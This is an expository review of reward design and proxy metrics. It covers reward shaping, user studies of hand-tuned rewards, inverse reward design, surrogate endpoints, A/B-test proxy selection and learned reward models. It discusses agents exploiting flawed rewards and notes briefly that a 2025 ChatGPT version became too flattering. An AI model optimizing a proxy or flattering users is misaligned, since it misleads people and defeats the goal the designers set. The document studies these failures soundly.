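If the car crashes with probability $q$, the two choices are equal when

$$0.8\,(1-q) - 10.1\,q = -1$$

which gives $q = 1.8/10.9$, or about 0.165. Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked unless the car crashes on more than about one trip in six. Since each trip is only 20 meters long, that is one crash every 110 meters. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

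In this example, the collision penalty would have to be about 1.8 million for driving and parking to score equally at one crash per million trips. An untrained car crashes so often that, with this penalty, it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues say a designer can avoid this by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

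The checks are less practical when someone has to imagine everything a car might do. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behavior in a domain as complex as driving. The review found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards and calls for an automatic one, perhaps starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations.

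### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means giving an agent partial credit for behavior that designers expect to lead to success. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers. For example, designers rewarded cars for overtaking or penalized them for leaving the center of the lane.

Such habits are usually good, but an agent can pursue them at the expense of the goal. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the racing game, a reward for staying near the center of the track kept cars from taking the best line through the corners. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight described which part of the reward was the true objective and which was there to help training.

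Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the original reward $r$ plus the change in potential:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If a robot has to reach a charger five meters away, with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential equal to minus the distance to the charger in meters, each meter towards the charger earns 1 extra point and each meter away loses 1. The robot gets 5 extra points for reaching the charger by any route, and nothing for going in circles. If the designer had rewarded steps forward without penalizing steps back, the robot could have earned unlimited points by pacing back and forth.

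The same cancellation happens in general. When the extra rewards are added up over a run of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term vanishes if the run goes on forever with $\gamma$ below 1, or if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. The second depends only on where the run started, so the agent can't affect it. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

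Ng, Harada and Russell established this in 1999. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that shaping preserves the order of all behaviors, good and bad, in endless tasks, provided the behaviors share a distribution of starting states. Shaping therefore also preserves any fault in the original reward. If a crash scored higher than staying parked before shaping, it still will afterwards.

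### Trial and error

Many designers set some weights, train an agent, look at what it does and then change the weights. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had worked this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 percent had done the same.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

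A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have matched the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of the participants added shaping, and 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards were valid, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

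The main cause was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that training adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This seems reasonable as a rating of how the agent is doing, but the best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on most steps and avoids long walks back from the food while thirsty.

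Participants also discarded good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes with an algorithm called DDQN, one person's rejected reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger, while the reward they submitted led to 1,031.

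A reward that suits one algorithm can fail with another. Booth and colleagues found a reward that scored 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C, another standard algorithm. When they repeated the test with more runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference. Changing an algorithm's settings also mattered. They ranked 5,196 rewards by performance with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

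This can happen because a hand-tuned reward both defines the task and guides a particular learner. The discount factor affects how much a distant meal counts compared with a drink now, and Booth and colleagues suggest that large rewards may keep training from converging if the algorithm also makes large updates. They recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps the chosen algorithm learn it. A designer can then tune the training reward freely and judge the result by the task reward. Knox and colleagues would allow changes to the task reward only when designers have learned something about what they want from an agent's behavior.

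### Testing a reward before training

A designer can test a reward without training an agent on it by asking whether it ranks examples of behavior as an expert would. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient puts a number on this agreement. An expert compares recorded runs, called trajectories, and a program works out the total reward that each run would earn. It then counts the pairs on which the expert and the reward agree ($P$) and disagree ($Q$), as well as those that only the reward ($X_0$) or only the expert ($Y_0$) treats as equal:

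$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although a sensible person would rather stay parked. The other five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. That looks fairly good even though the reward favors a one-in-ten chance of crashing over staying parked, because the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. Designers should therefore look at which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

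Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water grid world. They could all see 12 ranked runs with video clips. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time without the coefficient, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also saw a plot of the disagreements. They also reported less mental effort. But the ranking came from the task's known score, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when a real expert makes mistakes.

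*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and one of the researchers served as the expert, comparing 148 pairs of clips. All the participants could see the total reward for each clip, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. These averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points). Setting the weights was still slow, taking about 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

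Both studies needed recordings of varied behavior, including bad behavior, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use imagined outcomes instead. Their method, EARS, has two stages:

1. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task and settle on a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. They write each feature as a Python function and estimate its likely range.
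2. A program draws random values from those ranges to create pairs of imagined outcomes, and a labeler says which of each pair is better. For example, the choice might be between few critical cases after a long, strict lockdown and more cases after a mild one. The program fits weights to the answers, and keeps asking about pairs on which the remaining plausible weights disagree. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

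EARS produces a short weighted sum of named features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared it with rewards that a language model wrote directly, using the alignment coefficient and a known true reward. In an insulin-dosing task where the true reward put health risks first, the reward written directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27, while the EARS reward scored 0.85 with the same description. EARS did better in nearly all the other comparisons of this kind, but worse in a traffic task that traded speed against safe distances.

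The study had no human participants. The labels came from the true reward or from a language model, so nobody yet knows whether people can sensibly compare imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train agents on the rewards that EARS produced. Their 500 test runs came from agents trained on the true reward, and that training does not push agents to exploit errors in the EARS rewards.

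### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can test a reward only in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its written reward as evidence of what the designers want in those situations, and remain uncertain about what they want in other situations.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she tests the robot on maps with those terrains. It later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalize.

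The robot considers many possible sets of true weights, $w$, and asks how likely Alice would have been to write the reward $\tilde w$ if each set were correct. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment, $\tilde M$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

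$\tilde\phi$ describes the behavior that Alice's reward produces in training, such as the average number of steps on grass and on dirt, and $w^\top\tilde\phi$ scores that behavior under the candidate weights. $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief in those weights, and a larger $\beta$ means the robot trusts Alice's skill more. The denominator, $\tilde Z(w)$, adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Without it, weights that score all behavior highly would look the most plausible.

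Suppose that two candidates differ only in the weight they give lava, which is 0 in the first and −10 in the second. The training maps contain no lava, so both candidates fit Alice's reward equally well, and the robot can't rule out either. It must choose between a five-step route that crosses one square of lava and an eight-step route around it, where each step subtracts 1 point. The short route scores −5 under the first candidate and −15 under the second, while the long route scores −8 under both. A robot that took Alice's reward literally would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst case, so it goes around.

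In their simulations, this approach greatly reduced how often robots entered lava, even when they had no lava sensor. It worked less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that assigned every square to a familiar terrain. The robot considered only rewards that were weighted sums of sensor readings, and these were harder to match to behavior planned from the classifier's labels.

The main practical objection is that $\tilde Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation. The robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, to work out the behavior that reward would produce in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a sample of rewards, or treat Alice's reward as if it were a set of demonstrations of good behavior. Both methods still require planning, which the researchers did only on small grid maps with rewards that were weighted sums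 of features.

The robot's caution also makes it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases.

In Booth and colleagues' experiment, many participants wrote rewards that were valid in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones, which supports the idea that a written reward is most reliable in the situations its designer had in mind. But 17 percent of the rewards were invalid even in the easy layouts. The formula accounts for random mistakes of this kind through $\beta$, but not for a mistake that most designers share, such as rating each state separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

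## Choosing a metric from past experiments

A designer who writes a reward by hand must rely mostly on judgment about what leads to success. Online platforms have more evidence because they keep the results of thousands of randomized tests. They can check which quick measurements moved in the same direction as the outcome they care about.

In such a test, usually called an A/B test, a platform randomly divides some users into two groups, shows one group a change, and estimates the change's effect from the difference between the groups. The platform's north-star metric is the outcome it most wants to improve, such as revenue over a year or the number of subscribers who stay. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Its standard case is a change to a ranking algorithm.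 The platform wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users over six months, but the test records only a week of clicks, comments and return visits. The paper notes that developers who adjust a chatbot may face a similar problem.

Waiting to measure the north star metric is rarely practical. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year, and a typical test lasts from three days to three months. The north star is also noisy. Suppose 90 percent of subscribers renew each month. With a million people in each group, the two renewal rates would typically differ by about 0.04 percentage points by chance alone. On a service with 200 million subscribers, a change that raised renewals by 0.02 points would keep 40,000 more people, but it would be hard to detect. Platforms therefore decide most tests with a faster or more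 sensitive metric.

### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of blood pressure. Lowering it does not make anyone feel better right away, but many trials have shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. A company with a new blood pressure drug therefore only has to show that it lowers blood pressure.

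A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the surrogate paradox.

The best-known case concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. People with more of these heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs reduced them, so regulators approved the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in 1,498 people who had had a heart attack and whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from arrhythmia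 at 3.6 times as high with the drugs. According to Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, the mistake led to thousands of deaths.

The drugs improved the surrogate but harmed patients in some other way. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of surrogates, because changes often affect the outcome through paths that don't involve the surrogate.

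Something similar happened at Facebook, as Sigerson and colleagues recount. The company removed some quality terms, including those that penalized clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. The workshop's experts consider such reversals rare and expect them mostly in tests of content quality, pricing or aggressive attempts to raise revenue. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. The experts also found that the short-run version of the north star, such as daily users during the test, is often hard to beat as a proxy.

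Correlations across individual users are weaker evidence than past tests. People with more free time click more and also stay longer, even if getting someone to click more would not make them stay. In a 21-month advertising test at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary user data often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. The experts therefore prefer to compare each change's effect on the proxy with its effect on the north star, across as many past tests as they can.

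### Proxy quality

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, provide a way to score a proxy for a particular test. The platform will act on the effect it measures on the proxy, but it cares about the true effect on the north star. They define proxy quality as the correlation between these two quantities across tests:

$$\text{proxy quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

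Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the north star. The signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across changes, and the noise is the variance of the error in measuring one such effect. Doubling the number of users halves the noise.

Suppose metric A follows the north star closely but is noisy, while metric B follows it less closely but is easy to measure.

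| | Correlation of true effects | Noise/signal in a small test | Quality in a small test | Noise/signal with 16 times the users | Quality with 16 times the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Metric B | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

B is the better proxy in the small test, and A is better in the large one. They are equally good when the test has about 5.6 times as many users as the small one. The choice of proxy therefore depends on the test's size as well as on the metrics.

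Quality also determines how often a proxy gets the direction of a change right. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, a proxy of quality $q$ gets the direction right with probability $1/2 + \arcsin(q)/\pi$. In the small test, A would be right 60 percent of the time and B 67 percent. In the large test, A would be right 76 percent of the time and B 70 percent.

### Combining several metrics

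A platform can also use a weighted average of several metrics, called a composite. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that choosing the weights is the same mathematical problem as choosing an investment portfolio, where an investor wants a high return for the amount of risk. A metric's "return" is the covariance between the true effects on that metric and on the north star. The "risk" is the variance of the measured effects on the composite, including noise. The best weights maximize the composite's return divided by the square root of this variance, which is called the Sharpe ratio in finance. Two metrics that measure nearly the same thing will not both get large weights.

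For example, suppose that A and B move together only because both follow the north star, that their true effects have the same variance, and that their measurement errors are unrelated. In the small test, the best composite gives A 17 percent of the weight and has a quality of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for B alone. With 16 times the users, A's weight rises to 59 percent and the quality to 0.79.

Tripuraneni and colleagues evaluated their method on 307 past tests of an industrial recommendation system, using three metrics picked by experts. They repeatedly chose weights from three-quarters of the tests and scored them on the rest. Their method adjusted the weights to each test's size, and they compared it with one that used fixed weights.

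| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with adjusted weights | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Composite with fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| First metric alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Second metric alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Third metric alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the metric showed a statistically significant effect. The proxy score counts the tests in which the proxy and the north star both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they moved in opposite directions, and rescales the result. The first metric agreed well with the north star but rarely moved, and the second moved often but agreed less well. The composites moved about three times as often as the first metric without losing agreement. Adjusting the weights to the size of the test brought a smaller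 gain. The proxy score is only a rough check because the measured north star it relies on is noisy.

A composite of three named metrics is still easy to read, which helps people who decide whether to launch a change understand why the number moved. Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop's experts were generally skeptical of "black box" predictions built from many variables, because decision-makers lose trust in a metric when nobody can explain its movements. Adjusting the weights for each test makes the composite somewhat harder to explain, because the same movements in the three metrics can then favor launching in one test but not in another.

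### Shared sampling error

To calculate proxy quality, a platform needs the correlation between true effects, but its archive contains only measured ones. The errors in those measurements are related, because the platform measures both metrics on the same users. Suppose that, by chance, slightly more enthusiastic people end up in the group that sees a change. They will click more and also renew more, so both metrics will seem to improve even if the change did nothing. Over hundreds of tests, clicks and renewals will then appear to rise and fall together:

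$$\text{observed covariance} = \text{covariance of true effects} + \text{covariance of sampling errors}$$

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated tests in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of $(0.2 + 2 \times 0.7)/(1 + 2)$, or about 0.53, which makes a poor proxy look fairly good.

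*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding more tests of the same size does not remove this bias, because each new test has the same kind of error and the average converges on the wrong value. Larger tests reduce the bias. The usual correction is to estimate how the two metrics vary together among individual users, calculate how much covariance this would create in a test of a given size, and subtract it. Another method is to split each test's users at random and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the north star in the other, so that the two errors come from different people and are unrelated.

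Shared error also distorts the evaluation of a decision rule, such as "launch the version with the most clicks". The winning version probably owes part of its lead to chance differences between the groups of users, and those differences also raise its measured north star. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this by picking the winner with some of the users and measuring its benefit with the others. Using this method on 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated that a new rule, which Netflix adopted, would increase the total gain in the north star by 33 percent.

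### When correcting the error makes the choice worse

Subtracting the shared error gives a better estimate of how closely experiments' effects on a metric follow their effects on the north star. But a platform choosing a proxy needs to rank the candidates correctly, and Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that the correction can make the ranking worse.

The paper illustrates this with two candidate metrics:

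| | Covariance of true effects | Shared error | Observed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy. It is ahead by 0.8 before the correction and by 0.2 after it, so both methods would rank A first with unlimited tests. With a limited number, the observed covariances are uncertain, and subtracting the shared error doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the standard error of the gap is 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98 percent of the time and the corrected one about 69 percent. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many tests to be equally reliable.

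The example depends on the better proxy also having more shared error. This is plausible, because shared error reflects how closely two metrics are related among individual customers, and closely related metrics may also respond similarly to changes. But clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases even though customers who click more usually buy more. In that case, shared error would make clicks look like a better proxy than they are.

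Provenzano, of the online retailer Zalando, checked this in an archive of 262 tests with 69 candidate metrics. He split the customers in half to measure how well each candidate followed the north star, so that shared error could not affect the result. Candidates with more shared error tended to follow the north star better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. However, most of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 basic metrics. For those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

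He then simulated archives with similar properties, where the correct ranking is known. For each method, he calculated pair accuracy, the probability that the method puts two candidates in the right order.

| Method | Shared error | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects only for noise in the proxy | Kept | 0.854 |
| No correction | Kept | 0.817 |
| Corrects for noise in the proxy and some shared error | Partly removed | 0.788 |
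| Corrected covariance divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects | Removed | 0.730 |
| Corrected covariance divided by the standard deviation of those effects | Removed | 0.643 |

Every method received the exact size of the shared error, so better estimates of it would not have helped. When Provenzano reran the simulation without shared error, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 0.602, below that of most corrected methods. The uncorrected method's earlier lead had come from the information in the shared error.

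Provenzano also ranked the candidates on half of the real tests, then used the other half to check how well a candidate's score predicted the average north-star effect of the changes it would have launched. The uncorrected method's rank correlation was 0.249, while the methods that fully removed the shared error ranged from 0.124 to 0.211. For these figures, he used some customers to determine which changes would have launched and others to measure the benefit. When he used the same customers for both, the uncorrected method's correlation rose to 0.562. A platform that evaluated its proxy this way would think it predicted benefits more than twice as well as it did.

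These results come from one archive on one platform, and none of the differences between methods on the real tests was statistically significant by itself. The north star was also unusually hard to measure, because true effects accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in its measured effects. For the typical candidate, a few tests had so much influence that the archive provided only as much information as about ten equally informative tests. In simulations with 262 tests where true effects accounted for 60 percent of the variation, one of the full corrections did better than no correction. Provenzano therefore recommends that platforms repeat the split-half check on their own archives before deciding whether to correct.

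His north star metric was profit during the test and the following four weeks. The study therefore provides evidence about handling noise, but little evidence about whether a proxy predicts outcomes a year later.

### Blending a proxy with the north star

A platform can often measure the north star during a test, but not precisely enough to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding such tests with a weighted average of the two measured effects:

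$$\hat Z = a\,\hat P + (1-a)\,\hat Y$$

$\hat P$ is the measured effect on the proxy, $\hat Y$ is the measured effect on the north star, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The platform launches the change if $\hat Z$ is significantly greater than zero. Chou chooses $a$ to maximize the expected gain in the north star from all launches. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

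$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\,\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects, and $\Omega$ contains those of the metrics among individual users. $\Gamma$ lists the covariance of each metric's true effects with the true effects on the north star, $n$ is the number of users in each group, and $z$ sets how strong the evidence must be for a launch. The term with $\Omega$ penalizes noisy metrics, but it shrinks as $n$ grows, and the north star eventually gets all the weight.

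Chou applied this method to a Netflix program whose north star metric was plays, using clicks as a proxy that was about six times as sensitive. Based on 15 past tests, the best rule used only clicks for tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group. At 5 million, the typical size, it gave clicks 52 percent of the weight and plays 48 percent. At 25 million, it gave plays about 90 percent. The blend had the highest expected gain at every size, but this does not test the method on new launches, because Chou chose the weights to maximize that gain under the same statistical model.

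Relying on a proxy alone becomes riskier as tests get larger, and blending also reduces this risk. Suppose a change raises clicks but not plays. A small test may miss the rise in clicks, but a large one will almost certainly detect it, so a clicks-only rule becomes more likely to launch the useless change. In Chou's simulations, the proxy-only rule launched more such changes as tests grew, unless the true effects on the two metrics were perfectly correlated. The blended rule launched far fewer, and its error rate fell as tests grew.

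### When new changes differ from past ones

All these methods assume that a new change resembles those tested in past experiments. Tripuraneni and colleagues formally assume that the true effects of past and future changes are independent draws from the same distribution. They call this a strong assumption, but they found no significant evidence against it in their data.

The workshop's experts generally agreed that a proxy works well only for tests like the ones it was learned from. A formula learned from changes to notifications, for instance, could be very misleading for changes to ranking. Even a large archive of tests may lack the most important cases, because teams usually stop a test early if the results are terrible. Platforms therefore have few long-run records of very harmful changes.

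In medicine, the link between a surrogate and an outcome can differ between trials because the patients differ or because doctors give the treatment differently. To allow for this, Hsiao and Parast's method uses past trials to estimate how much the link tends to vary, then simulates many versions of the link that could apply to a new trial. The share of simulations in which the treatment harms patients is the estimated risk of a surrogate paradox. But the method still assumes that the link in the new trial varies in the same way as it did in past trials.

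The assumption is less likely to hold when a team optimizes the chosen metric directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where, in past tests, changes that raised engagement after 7 days also tended to raise it after 60 days. A team told to raise the 7-day figure could send every user a notification every seven days. More people would open the app on the day engagement is measured, but they wouldn't necessarily find it more useful. The past tests would provide little evidence about this change, because earlier teams had raised the 7-day figure in other ways.

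A recommendation algorithm trained on the 7-day figure could try far more ways of raising it than any team could, which makes over-optimization more likely. Short tests may not reveal the problem. In 2025, users in OpenAI's tests seemed to like a version of ChatGPT that turned out to be too flattering.

The workshop's experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term test, and that even a few are valuable for checking a proxy. If a platform plans to optimize the proxy, some of those tests should cover changes that teams or algorithms made specifically to raise it, because past experiments are least informative about these changes.

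## Learning a reward from human judgements

A platform can use past experiments to choose a metric only if it eventually measures the outcome it cares about, and for some goals no such measurement is ever available. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A chatbot could tell them to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, or it could say that panic is a normal reaction and suggest one quick run-through followed by rest. Most people could pick out the kinder reply even though few could write a formula for it.

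In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training on a reward learned from human judgements. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as working it out, but they expect it to hold if the answer comes with an explanation.

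### From comparisons to a policy

The usual procedure for language models has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and collect two or more answers to each prompt.
2. Labelers pick the better answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is often easier and more reliable than giving each answer a score. If a labeler ranks four answers, the ranking provides six pairs.
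3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. They usually start from a language model and, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, replace its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number.
4. They train the policy to produce answers that get high numbers, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting policy.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $A$ is

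$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted chance that the labeler picks $A$ depends only on the gap between the scores, which is $A$'s score minus $B$'s. A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1.1 means 75 percent, and a gap of 2.2 means 90 percent. The loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. With a gap of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the labeler picks $A$ and 1.39 if the labeler picks $B$. If three out of four labelers pick $A$, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.1.

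The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which may differ from how much better it is. If every labeler notices a spelling mistake but only some notice a dangerous error in a drug dose, the spelling mistake will produce the larger gap.

The predicted probabilities can also be wrong. When a well-calibrated model gives a 75 percent chance, it is right about three times in four. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but that some did well on only one of the two measures.

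For robots and other agents that act over many steps, developers also have to assume what labelers are comparing. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which makes buying a lottery ticket look like a good decision whenever the ticket wins. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes instead that people compare how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones available. If people do choose this way, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, which the usual assumption doesn't guarantee. In tests with human preferences, the paper's assumption also tended to produce better policies.

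### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other and also contains one more correct fact. Labelers choose it 75 percent of the time. One reward model could give 1.1 points per 100 words, and another could give 1.1 points per correct fact. Both predict 75 percent for every pair, so they have exactly the same loss. They disagree about a long wrong answer:

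| | Rewards length | Rewards accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words, no correct facts | 5.5 | 0 |
| 100 words, two correct facts | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Predicted chance that people prefer the long answer | 99% | 10% |

A few hundred pairs that set a long wrong answer against a short right one would help to choose between these models, but another million pairs like the existing ones would not.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show that reward models trained on the same comparisons can be about equally accurate but prefer different answers. They trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then built five reward models from each, using the same comparisons. For both summaries and chatbot answers, the accuracies of the 25 reward models on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models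 built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Combining the scores of several reward models helped, except where they all made the same mistake, such as giving a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

### Low error and high regret

A learned reward can have low error on test comparisons and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns much less true reward than the best policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons labeled according to a known true reward, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

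| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached from in front of the face, so moving towards the mouth and moving towards the back of the head were almost indistinguishable in the data. The learned reward was for moving towards the back of the head, and it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. Reinforcement learning worked well on this incorrect reward. The resulting policy averaged 277 points under it, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the true reward.

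*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that more data does not always fix this. In a simplified example, answer A is truly 1.1 points better than both B and C, and the data contain 9,999 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. There is a 25 percent chance that the labeler picks C over A. If so, the best fit gives C the highest score the model allows, and a policy that maximizes the score will always answer C. The expected regret is 25 percent of 1.1, or about 0.28 points, and another million comparisons of A with B would leave it unchanged. The problem would barely affect the test error, because only one comparison in 10,000 involves C.

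Test error is an average over the answers that people compared, while optimization selects the answer with the highest score, which may be high because of a lack of data. Zhu and colleagues proved that the estimated reward converges to the true one on the kinds of comparison in the data. They also proved that, for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1. Their theorem applies to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which are much simpler than a neural network.

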